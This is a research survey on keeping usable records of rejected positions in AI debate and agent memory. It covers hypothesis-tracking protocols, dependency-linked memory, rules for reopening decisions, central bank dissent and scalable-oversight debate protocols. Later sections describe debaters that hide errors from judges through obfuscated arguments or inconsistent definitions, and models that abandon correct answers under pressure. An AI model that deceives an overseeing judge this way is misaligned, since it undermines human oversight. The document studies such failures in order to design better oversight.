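The same discovery did vindicate some other claims. One concerned a restricted version of the problem, in which the points have integer coordinates and lie on three horizontal lines, at heights 0, 1 and 2, and the computer looks for a non-horizontal line through three of them. This version is equivalent to 3SUM, so a fast algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. The discovery did not affect others, such as the claim that the Orthogonal Vectors problem is hard. That problem is to decide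 whether, among n lists of zeros and ones, there are two that never have a 1 in the same place. Its supposed difficulty rests on a different hypothesis, about logical formulas, which has not been refuted.

| Claim that lost a debate | Reason it lost | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fast algorithm exists for points on the three horizontal lines | Equivalent to 3SUM | Vindicated |
| A fast algorithm exists for points anywhere in the plane | At least as hard as 3SUM | Reinstated, still open |
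| A fast algorithm exists for Orthogonal Vectors | A separate hypothesis | Still rejected |

If a record gives the reason as "related to 3SUM", readers can't tell the first two cases apart. The record has to include the direction of the dependency.

Reinstatement can still make a claim much more likely. Suppose the judge had given the 3SUM hypothesis a 95% chance of being true. The debater's claim had to be false if the hypothesis was true, and the judge gave it a 40% chance of being true if the hypothesis was false. The claim's probability before October was therefore 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. Once the hypothesis is refuted, the claim's probability rises twentyfold to 40%. That is a good reason to read the sketch, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

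The hypothesis had always been false, rather than becoming false in October 2026, so the judge relied on a false premise from the start, however reasonable that was. It is still unknown whether the verdict itself was wrong.

### Supported, refuted or dormant

Several systems published in 2026 keep such records for AI agents. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for agents that do scientific research. For each hypothesis, the agent records a statement, a testable prediction, any earlier hypotheses it was derived from, and a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The agent can change the degree of belief only by attaching evidence and explaining the change in writing. It may mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it can mark the hypothesis as dormant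 and state why. New entries never overwrite old ones.

In the invented case, the debater's claim would have been refuted at 0.02. At 0.4 it would be neither supported nor refuted, and dormant would be the right state if nobody could check the sketch. Takahara and Mizoguchi treat supported, refuted and dormant as final states, but an agent could bring a refuted claim back by deriving a new hypothesis from it.

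They tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation model favours, and why. In one case, the agent initially gave a hypothesis about the arrangement of atoms a belief of only 0.45. Two tests raised this to 0.83, and the hypothesis became part of the final explanation. On one of the questions, they also ran an agent with the same model, GPT-5.5, and ordinary planning tools. That agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the protocol, new evidence led directly to a recorded change of belief 78% of the time, partly because the tool for attaching evidence also prompts for an updated belief. The comparison covered only three runs of each agent and did not measure which agent's conclusions were more often right.

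The agent also judges the soundness of its evidence itself. Every hypothesis that it initially gave a belief above 0.7 ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that its first guesses may have been good, or that it may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. Weaker models kept worse records. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to any of its three hypotheses.

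### Withdrawing a verdict when its support fails

Wang, Wu and colleagues studied agents that check software and other products before publishing them, and remember which ones passed. In one example, a library passed because a model it uses had passed, and the model had passed because its digital signing key was valid. Much later, a notice reports that someone has revoked the key. The notice doesn't mention the library, and the agent's note on the library doesn't mention the key. The agent's notes were accurate when it wrote them, but the library should no longer pass.

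The memory system Tether stores each verdict with links to the exact versions of the things it depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If any linked item has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can check it again.

In simulated histories, 1,364 items should have failed because of a problem somewhere in their dependencies. The agent published 844 of them (62%) when it used a memory similar to Tether but without links between items. With Tether, it published 4 (0.3%) and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Treating every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, found a similar reduction in work in a small test of office workflows. After a policy changed, recorded dependencies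 cut the number of repeated tasks from 18 to 3 over three runs, and the results were just as up to date.

These savings depend on someone recording the links. When users mentioned a dependency in a different session from the verdict, Tether missed some of the links, and the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the items it should have held back. It wrongly published 1 of the 370 items whose chain of links was complete and 40 of the 81 that had a link missing. The best time to record a supporting assumption is therefore when the judge rules, while the argument that used it is still in view.

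Wang and colleagues tested their method on approvals that had lost their support, but not on rejections. The method should also work for the rejection of the debater's claim, by changing "rejected" to "unsettled" when an assumption behind the rejection fails.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use four states instead of three. Suppose an agent notes that a hotel has rooms, recommends the hotel, plans a trip around it, and then learns that it is sold out. The note about rooms becomes "superseded", the recommendation "needs verification", and the plan is kept as "historical only". Unrelated notes stay "active". The system deletes nothing, because a user may later ask what the plan used to be.

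On 300 test questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. In the clearest result, a system that rewrote old notes when new facts arrived answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. An operator who replaces a rejected position with the latest view of it should expect a similar loss of accuracy on questions about the past.

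The evidence for tracing consequences through the links is weaker. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each test case had only six old notes, and the answering model usually saw the new fact anyway, so tracing could add little. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, which avoided the problem that caused most of Tether's failures.

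### Keeping the refused material

Judging a question again requires more than a record of the verdict. *Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a database in which AI agents propose changes and a set of rules accepts or refuses each one. The database stores a signed verdict for every decision, along with the rule applied and the agent that proposed the change. When the rules refuse a change, the database keeps the verdict but discards the change itself.

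Brown amended a rule partway through a series of 56 decisions, then tested whether a reviewer could reproduce them. For all 50 acceptances, applying the old rule to the old data gave the original result. Under the amended rule, all 50 would have looked like mistakes, which is a good reason to store a judge's instructions with its rulings. For the 6 refusals, the reviewer could confirm which rules had been in force but could not reproduce the outcome, because the refused changes were gone.

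Brown chose this design deliberately and points out that the agent's own log can preserve the attempted change. The design also keeps refused material out of the live database, where false or hostile text could mislead other agents. But an operator who copied the design for debates would have a signed statement that the claim about points had lost its debate in the spring of 2026, and no sketch to check in October. Storing the sketch in a separate archive would avoid both problems.

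### More logging without structure

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that an operator who instead logs everything and leaves a future model to work out what mattered won't be able to answer some yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether confidential information leaked. Suppose one agent reads files on a secret merger and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted and both appear in the log, but the log does not show whether the message contained anything from the files.

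Janssen concludes that a record can settle such a question only if it includes the type of each event (here, that the files were confidential) and the relation between the events (that the message drew on the files). A longer log without this information would leave the question open. Janssen calls this requirement evidentiary adequacy and stresses that it is necessary but not sufficient, since a record can meet it and still be false.

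To tell whether the ruling in the 3SUM case depended on an unproved claim, a reader needs the claim's type ("hypothesis, not theorem") and its relation to the ruling ("the judge relied on it"). A log that lists only speech times and the winner contains neither. A full transcript may contain both, but somebody has to infer them, possibly for thousands of debates at once.

Janssen predicts that adding more logs without types and relations will bring less and less benefit, and plans to test the criterion by giving expert panels three kinds of record, but the report contains no results yet. The experiments with Tether offer some indirect support. When the model writing the notes and the agent reading them could both see the entire contents of the memory without links, the agent still published 25% of the items that should have failed because of an earlier problem. This was down from 62%, but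 recording the links was far more effective.

The existence of a log can also give false assurance. Brown removed or altered parts of the records of Quipu's decisions in 56 of 64 test cases. A check that tested only whether a log existed classified the evidence as sufficient in all 64.

A structured record can also fail if it requires the wrong fields. Salas wrote a rule that blocked a decision when the case file lacked certain kinds of document. It worked on the files it was designed for, but on the first set of files produced separately, it blocked decisions on every file, complete or incomplete. The seven fields above could fail in the same way, so an operator should try them on debates someone else recorded before making them compulsory.

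## When to reopen a decision

A structured record lets somebody judge a rejected position again, but an operator still has to decide when that is worth doing. Judging again takes time and money, and the second judge may replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

### A rule for reopening

Let q be the chance that a second look replaces a wrong decision with a right one, and w the chance of a wrong flip. B is the benefit of a correct flip, H is the harm of a wrong one, and c is the cost of judging again. Reopening is worthwhile if

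qB − wH > c.

Suppose q is 8%, w is 2%, B and H are both 100, and judging again costs 3. The expected benefit is 8 and the expected harm is 2, so the net gain is 8 − 2 − 3 = 3.

Often nothing justifies reopening a decision today, but the operator keeps the record in case something does later. If there is a 5% chance of an event that would make these figures apply, the record is worth up to 0.05 × 3, or 0.15. It is worth less if the operator might miss the event, or if a new judge could reconstruct the losing argument without the record.

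Both flip rates depend on how likely the original decision is to be wrong. If the decision has a 10% chance of being wrong and a new judge is right 80% of the time, the chance of a correct flip is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8% as before, but the chance of a wrong flip is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Reopening now loses 13 on average. With this judge and the same values of B, H and c, reopening is worthwhile only if the decision has more than a 23% chance of being wrong. GPT-4o also made more wrong flips than correct ones when it reviewed split votes in a study by He and colleagues.

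B and H need not be equal. Once people have relied on a decision, overturning it disrupts their plans even if the new answer is right. This is one reason the US Supreme Court considers reliance before it overrules a precedent.

### Changes that justify a second look

Five kinds of change can tip the calculation towards reopening.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A supporting assumption fails | The decision is more likely to be wrong, so q rises and w falls |
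| New evidence appears | The same, if it favours the losing side |
| A better judge becomes available | q rises and w falls, although the decision is no more doubtful than before |
| The stakes rise | B and H grow while c stays the same |
| Similar decisions turn out to be wrong | Every decision of that kind becomes more doubtful |

The first two are the most familiar. In the invented 3SUM debate, the rejected claim's chance of being true rose from 2% to 40% when one assumption failed.

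A better judge can justify reopening a decision even when no fact has changed. For the decision with a 10% chance of being wrong, the new judge has to be right more than 93% of the time. The operator should measure the new judge's accuracy on similar questions with known answers, because a new model may have inherited the old one's mistakes.

Higher stakes can justify reopening a decision because judging again takes about as much work for a trivial question as for an important one. At the original flip rates of 8% and 2%, a second look gains only 2.4 when B and H are 40, which is less than its cost of 3. If someone later wants to use the same answer where B and H are 100, the second look gains 6. But if the judge is so poor that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, higher stakes make the loss larger.

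A run of similar errors casts doubt on decisions that nobody has checked. Suppose the operator estimates that 10% of a judge's rulings are wrong, based on one error in ten earlier cases. The operator then checks ten more rulings of the same kind and finds four wrong. That is five errors in twenty, so the estimate for the remaining rulings rises to 25%, just above the 23% at which even the judge who is right 80% of the time becomes worth using.

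### Good's theorem and fallible judges

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that seems to make such caution unnecessary. He showed that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, so a rational person has no reason to refuse it.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof that looking at the evidence before choosing can't be worse on average than choosing now. Someone who chooses now takes the option with the best average result across all possible findings. Someone who looks first can still take that option whatever the evidence shows, but can also switch if a finding makes another option better. Looking first is therefore better on average if at least one possible finding would change the choice. Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the argument in the 1920s.

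Suppose a decision has a 90% chance of being right, and that a right decision is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. Keeping it has an expected value of 90. A free second opinion that is right 80% of the time will disagree with the decision in 26% of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the decision is still right 69% of the time (0.18 ÷ 0.26). An ideal reasoner would therefore keep the decision whether or not the second opinion agrees, and expect 90, while an operator who automatically adopts the second opinion would expect 80.

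If the second opinion is right 95% of the time, the decision is wrong in 68% of disagreements. The ideal reasoner now switches whenever the two disagree, which raises the expected value to 95.

According to Skyrms, the theorem assumes that getting the evidence uses no resources and that looking at it doesn't change the facts that matter. It also assumes that the decision-maker is certain they will interpret the evidence correctly and then choose the best option. Reopening an AI debate uses resources, and the judge may misread the new material, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a second look will help.

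Evidence can do harm in other ways too. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, learning who the villain is would spoil a crime novel for someone who wants to read it. Reopening a decision could have a similar effect if users stopped trusting a sound answer when they heard it was under review. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision theories, the theorem also doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs. An operator has imprecise beliefs if they can say only that a ruling has a 10% to 40% chance of being wrong.

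The example with the free second opinion suggests that the operator should weigh a new verdict against the original one, taking into account how accurate each judge is, instead of automatically accepting the latest verdict.

### Split votes at central banks

An operator might also treat a split vote as a sign that a decision will not last. AI systems have no long history of revisited decisions to test this against, but central banks do. Their committees vote on an interest rate and return to the same question a few weeks later.

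Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that votes at the Bank of England help to predict later rate changes, even after accounting for market expectations. The study used skew, the average rate that members voted for minus the rate the committee adopted. In February 2026, for example, five members of the Bank's committee voted to hold the rate at 3.75% and four voted to cut it to 3.5%. The average vote was 3.64%, so the skew was −0.11 percentage points, which pointed to a later cut. Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks’ Voting Records and Future Policy*, used the same measure and found that it helped to predict the next decision in all five countries they tested, after controlling for the previous rate change and market expectations.

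Horváth and colleagues also did a simpler count, taking meetings that left the rate unchanged although at least a quarter of the members wanted to move it in one direction, and checking whether the next meeting moved it that way. VoxEU's *Central banks voting records and future policy* adds a figure for the United States and reports how often each bank left its rate unchanged. The last column below follows from those figures.

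| Country | Next meeting moved the minority's way | Share of all meetings that changed the rate, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 80% | 38% |
| Czech Republic | 71% | 34% |
| Hungary | 67% | 35% |
| Poland | 64% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 54% | 31% |
| United States | 54% | 48% |

The second column is only a rough baseline, because rate changes tend to come in runs. Still, a sizeable minority that lost a vote usually got its way at the next meeting.

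An outvoted AI answer doesn't necessarily have a similar chance of prevailing to a dissent on a central bank's committee. The committee's dissenters vote again at the next meeting, so four dissenters out of nine members need to persuade only one colleague. Whoever wrote an archived dissent normally has no vote when a new judge reopens the question. A later rate change also doesn't prove that the earlier decision was wrong, because the economy may have changed.

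A dissent can go out of date as easily as a decision, as recent votes at the Bank of England show. According to the table in EnergyExch's *UK MPC Official Bank Rate Votes*, the committee voted 5–4 against cutting interest rates in November 2025, then cut them in December. It voted 5–4 against a cut again in February 2026, and a cut in March seemed likely. Then war broke out in the Middle East and oil prices rose. *Can MPC voting history predict next interest rate move?* (Rickman, 2026) recounts that all nine members, including February's four dissenters, voted in March to hold. By July, three members wanted an increase.

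Votes are also less informative when members follow one another. VoxEU describes simulations in which voting records predicted policy only if members voted independently enough. Real data come from the US Federal Reserve, where some regional bank presidents attend meetings and state a preferred rate but have no vote. Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Is the U.S. Fed Voting Record Informative about Future Monetary Policy?*, examined 74 meetings between 1987 and 1996. They found that the voters' disagreements predicted the next move, but adding the non-voters' preferences did not improve the prediction. The non-voters' preferred rates differed from those of the chairman, Alan Greenspan, by only 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.20 for the voters. Gerlach-Kristen and Meade (2010), in *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?*, found that the alphabetical voting order and the number of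 dissents already cast also influenced whether a member dissented.

The five-country study found that the Czech central bank's vote counts were informative even during the several years when the bank published them without names. It also found that the Polish bank's votes predicted the decision at the following meeting, although the bank published them only after that meeting. The vote count is therefore worth keeping even where an operator can't say who cast which vote.

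It is less certain how long a split stays informative. Horvath and Jonasova (2014), in *Central Banks Voting Records, Financial Crisis and Future Monetary Policy*, found that votes predicted the next decision at every bank in their sample that is recognised as independent. At some banks, votes also helped predict decisions further ahead, but they stopped doing so during the financial crisis.

Some disagreement never appears in the votes. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, studied the minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which are published three weeks after each meeting. They used an index of hidden dissent, which scores the discussion for language typical of formal dissents. Adding the index to a model built on 123 public data series reduced errors in economic growth forecasts by 4% to 6%. The committee's own statements about risk did not improve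 the forecasts. The study tested forecasts of growth, so it does not show that the committee set the wrong rate. It does suggest that an operator who stores only the votes will lose some useful disagreement.

A split vote is a fair reason to schedule an early review, and the reviewer should first ask what has changed since the vote.

### How decisions age

A unanimous decision can also become outdated when the facts behind it change. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives a formula for how quickly this happens. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds after time t is e^(−λt). If a decision depends on several independent facts, their rates add up. For example, if three such facts each change at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that all three still hold after two years is e^(−0.3 × 2) = e^(−0.6), or about 55%.

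| Years since the last check | One assumption holds | All three hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 2 | 82% | 55% |
| 5 | 61% | 22% |

An operator could use this to set review dates. For example, keeping the chance that all three assumptions still hold above 74% would mean checking them every year. Checking an assumption usually takes less work than judging the question again, and if all three still hold, the next check is due a year later.

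The formula is a rough guide, because real facts often change in bursts and some have a known expiry date, such as the end of a contract. If the assumptions tend to fail together, the chance that all three still hold after two years is higher than the table suggests, up to the 82% for a single assumption. A decision may still be right after an assumption fails, because it had other support or because the losing side was wrong for a different reason.

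### The decision ledger

Waiting for a review date is risky if an assumption can fail overnight. Merimi and colleagues designed a system that matches incoming news to decisions people have already made. In one of their test cases, a user asks at 13:05 for a restaurant where they can walk in for dinner at 20:30, and the assistant picks Lovage Corner in the Bellhaven district. The district gets its electricity from the Gorran substation. At 18:40, the grid operator announces that emergency work there will cut the power from 19:50. The choice was right when the assistant made it, but the outage will make it wrong by dinner, and the announcement mentions neither the restaurant nor its district.

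The decision ledger works as follows:

1. When a model makes a decision, the ledger stores the options, the evidence, the time of the action and the last moment at which anyone can change the choice. It also stores a file of background facts.
2. A search program compares each new item of news with all the open decisions and sends it to the three that match best.
3. At the deadline, a model reads each decision together with the news it has received, and keeps or changes the choice. A decision that has received no news stands without another look.

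Merimi and colleagues express the accuracy of the final decisions as

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L].

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, and K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand. For a decision that should change, ρ is the chance that the decisive news arrives, S is the chance that the model switches if it does, and L is the chance that the model switches if it doesn't. If nobody looks at any news, K is 1 and ρ and L are 0, so accuracy is 1 − π however good the original evidence was.

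Step 2 depends on what the search program compares with the news. The text of the decision mentions Lovage Corner and Bellhaven but not the substation. The background file mentions the substation, but also a museum, a car park and other things that don't matter to somebody walking to dinner. As a compromise, the model writes three to eight watch conditions when it makes the decision, each describing an event that would stop the planned activity. It is instructed to name everything the activity depends on, including alternative names and suppliers, and to leave out whatever the user doesn't need. The list should include a power failure at the Gorran substation but not a closed tram line.

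The hardest test had 128 invented decisions, half of which should change. It also included 96 traps, which are notices about things mentioned in a decision's background file but irrelevant to the decision. The table compares the results of keyword search with those of two other methods.

| What the search compares with the news | Decisive notices delivered | Traps delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
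|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no news delivered) | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Text of the decision | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Text and full background file | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| No search (all news delivered) | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Watch conditions passed on nearly all the decisive news and few traps. Claude's accuracy differed only slightly between watch conditions and the full file, and that difference could be chance. Ministral 8B did significantly better with watch conditions than with the full file, because it handled irrelevant news badly.

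Sending each notice to five decisions instead of three raised the share of decisive notices delivered to 97% but nearly doubled the traps, to 38. A search that compares meanings instead of keywords delivered only 84% and missed the announcement about the substation. The results may also depend on which model writes the conditions. Claude wrote them for all three models in this test. In an easier test, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote its own conditions, which delivered 78% of the decisive news, compared with 84% for a search on the text of the decision alone.

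When decisive news arrived, the models switched in at least 90.6% of cases. The weaker models erred mainly by abandoning sound decisions. When the researchers delivered every related notice and nothing else, Claude kept all 64 decisions that should stand, while Qwen3-235B kept 40.6% and Ministral 8B kept 18.8%. Many of the errors concerned timing, and both weaker models abandoned every decision for which the disruption would end before the activity began.

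These rates show when a model is fit to review decisions. With the related notices delivered, Ministral 8B changed every decision it should have, for an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.188 + 0.5 × 1, or 59.4%. That beats the 50% from leaving every decision alone only because half the decisions needed changing. If only 5% needed changing and the rest received similar harmless notices, its accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.188 + 0.05, or about 23%, compared with 95% for leaving them alone. If both kinds of flip matter equally, Ministral's reviews do more good than harm only when more than 45% of decisions should change. For Qwen3-235B the figure is 37%. Claude's perfect score is encouraging, but a model that abandons 3% of sound decisions could easily make no errors in 64 cases.

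All of these data are synthetic, with fictional restaurants, districts and notices. Each notice states its facts plainly, and the decisions last from a few hours to three days. The background files always contained the relevant link, but in practice nobody may have recorded it. The ledger also treats all the news it receives as true, so a false report could overturn a sound decision. Merimi and colleagues present the study as a test of mechanisms and expect the numbers to differ on real news.

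Watch conditions would suit the losing side of an AI debate well, but nobody has tried them there yet. For the 3SUM ruling, a sufficient condition would have been "someone publishes a 3SUM algorithm with an exponent below 2". The US intelligence directive already calls for analysts to name such events but doesn't assign anyone to watch for them. A search program could do the watching.

### Repeated reopening

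If the losing side can keep asking for a new judgment until it wins, it will eventually win some cases by chance. Suppose each review has an independent 5% chance of overturning a correct decision. The chance that the decision survives ten reviews is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the wrong side wins about 40% of the time. In the ledger experiments, even Claude needlessly changed 9.4% of the sound decisions that received news but no trap. At that rate, five independent reviews would overturn 39% of sound decisions.

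Repeated reviews also do less and less good, because the first review corrects most of the errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a judge corrects 80% of the wrong decisions and overturns 5% of the right ones in each review. After each round, the losing sides whose challenges failed try again.

| Round | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Net change in right decisions |
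|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | +35 |
| 2 | 16 | 43 | −27 |
| 3 | 3 | 41 | −38 |

One round of review increases the number of right decisions, but after three rounds there are fewer than at the start. Real reviews are not fully independent, since the same model reading the same material will often repeat its verdict. This slows the loss of right decisions, but repeat reviews also correct fewer of the remaining errors. If the losing side rewords its case each time, some of the chance variation in verdicts returns.

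The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. Another is to require something new each time, such as a failed assumption or evidence that no earlier judge saw. In this example, a second round on the same material does more harm than good, but new evidence can make an error likely enough to justify another review.

An operator who doesn't want a fixed limit on the number of reviews can raise the standard of proof with each one. If the first review has at most a 2.5% chance of overturning a correct decision, and that maximum halves with each later review, the total risk stays below 5% however many reviews follow. But a losing side that is correct also finds it harder to win in later reviews. To set these standards, the operator has to know how often the judge is wrong at each level of confidence, which again requires questions with known answers.

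Another option is to have a second judge confirm each reversal. In the first round above, the judge would overturn 125 decisions. If an equally good judge, erring independently, had to agree before any reversal took effect, 64 corrections and about 2 wrong flips would remain. The net gain would be 62 right decisions instead of 35, and the check would require 125 extra reviews. The gain would be smaller if the two judges were models that shared many of their errors.

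All of these remedies depend on an accurate count of attempts, so the retained record should list every earlier review, including those that left the decision unchanged, with the material each judge saw.

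## Debate rules that leave a usable record

A second judge can use only the record of the first debate. The debate's rules largely determine what that record contains, because they set who answers independently, whether a debater may change position, and how much of each argument the judge examines. If an operator trains the debaters on the judge's rulings, the reward also affects what they write.

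### First answers and speaking order

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied ensembles of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. Only the first of the twelve statements was independent, because every later speaker had read the ones before it. When the stronger model spoke last instead of first, it had much less influence on the vote and the group was less accurate. To measure that influence, Xu and colleagues had to ask each model for its answer outside the discussion. An operator who had stored only the discussion could not have recovered those answers.

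*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that alternating turns can favour the second debater in debates before a judge. In a later study, Carro and colleagues therefore had their debaters write simultaneously. They also ran each debate with the positions of the two arguments swapped.

When debaters write their speeches simultaneously, neither can adapt its opening to the other's, which makes the openings more useful as a record. However, neither can answer what the other writes in the last round. With alternating turns, only the final speech goes unanswered. In both formats, the record should mark the claims that neither side had a chance to answer, so that a later judge doesn't mistake silence for agreement.

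### Debaters who may change position

In most debates before a judge, each side has to defend its answer to the end. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure that lets debaters give way:

1. Two models answer a question independently.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise, step or sub-question on which they differ.
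3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

The test used 620 graduate-level exam questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over three sets of questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

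| Basis for the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge reads two separate reports | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge reads a Disagreement Resolution transcript | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger model's first answer, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. The new procedure did better in ten of twelve combinations of judge, question set and model pair, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But with GPT-4o and Claude (last row), simply taking Claude's first answer would have been more accurate than using a judge with any of the transcripts. Stronger judges also did slightly better with debate. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models were cooperating honestly, and they did not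 use the procedure for training.

With Disagreement Resolution, operators also need to store each model's first answer, because there is usually no losing side left at the end. The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. On every question, one model had started with the right answer, so a record of first answers would have contained it every time the procedure failed.

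The models often abandoned correct answers. GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer on 86% of the turns it began with the right one, and Kimi K2 did so on 27%, as calculated from the published frequencies. Their stated confidence would not have revealed the bad switches. Judging by its scores, GLM-4.6 reported high confidence on nearly every switch, right or wrong. A record of each switch should therefore include the crux that prompted it, so that a later judge can check it.

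### One branch of a large argument

Debaters who disagree about a large piece of work can narrow the dispute step by step, a method called recursive debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function to show the value is right, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that a different version is installed. A human judge can quickly check the version without reading the rest of the program.

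The judge in this example has ruled on a version number. Most of the program remains unexamined, and the ruling may no longer hold once somebody upgrades the library.

The unexamined part of an argument grows quickly with the argument's size. Suppose a debater supports each claim with five sub-claims and the debate goes four levels deep. The debater states 20 sub-claims, and the debate follows one at each level, leaving the other 16 unexamined. The complete argument would have 5⁴, or 625, end points, and the judge rules on only one of them.

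*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a form of debate with a similar gap. One debater works through a long computation, and the other accepts each step or stops to challenge it. The judge checks only the challenged step, and whoever is right about it wins. The opponent accepted the earlier steps, perhaps only because it noticed nothing wrong, and the debaters never write out the later ones.

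Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could also define the same term differently in two sub-claims. A judge who sees only the end of one branch would miss this, so sub-claims need to be stored with their definitions.

One older design, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out the whole argument. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every part of the code works. That would leave the fullest record, but the debate would no longer save work by following a single branch. A less demanding rule would have each debater list, before the ruling, the unexamined sub-claims it would have challenged, much as a lawyer makes an offer of proof.

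### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent has to find the false sub-claim, which an obfuscated argument can make practically impossible. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by requiring the opponent only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. They corrected an error in the proposal's main theorem in July 2026. They call the debater who makes the argument Alice and the one who estimates Bob.

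1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, which together imply a new probability for the claim above them.
4. If the new probability differs from his earlier one, Alice gains if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses if she named the wrong one. Bob's reward is the reverse.
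5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probability.

The false argument that 8,633 is prime, described earlier, shows why this helps. Both debaters know that its 24 claims contain a mistake, but neither knows where. Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He can then consistently give each claim a 23/24 chance of being true and the conclusion a zero chance. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 1/24 and she gains almost nothing from the confusion she created.

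The proof's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims. This is too large to be practical for 24 sub-claims at once, so Alice would have to spread them over several levels. The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, not to each one.

Honest debaters are also at a disadvantage, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about many sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each sub-claim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for a fixed number ρ. A correct argument that fails this condition can lose. They regard this as a loss of usefulness but not of safety, since false arguments still lose on average.

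The transcript would contain a probability for every sub-claim, including those nobody examined. A later reader could start with the sub-claims Bob doubted most. But Bob never has to argue, so the reader would have to work out what was wrong with them.

### How one error can reverse a conclusion

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and marks each as true or false. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to these answers, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities explained below, and the debate continues on that one until a human judge checks the last sub-claim.

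In one example, a claim counts as true if a majority of published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is actually false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a 1/4 chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of finding one of these miscounted papers. If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error can reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

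The number ρ measures this difference. Its full name is fractional block sensitivity, and its definition has three parts:

- A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all of its answers together would reverse the conclusion.
- Each sub-claim receives a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1.
- ρ is the smallest total weight that makes this possible.

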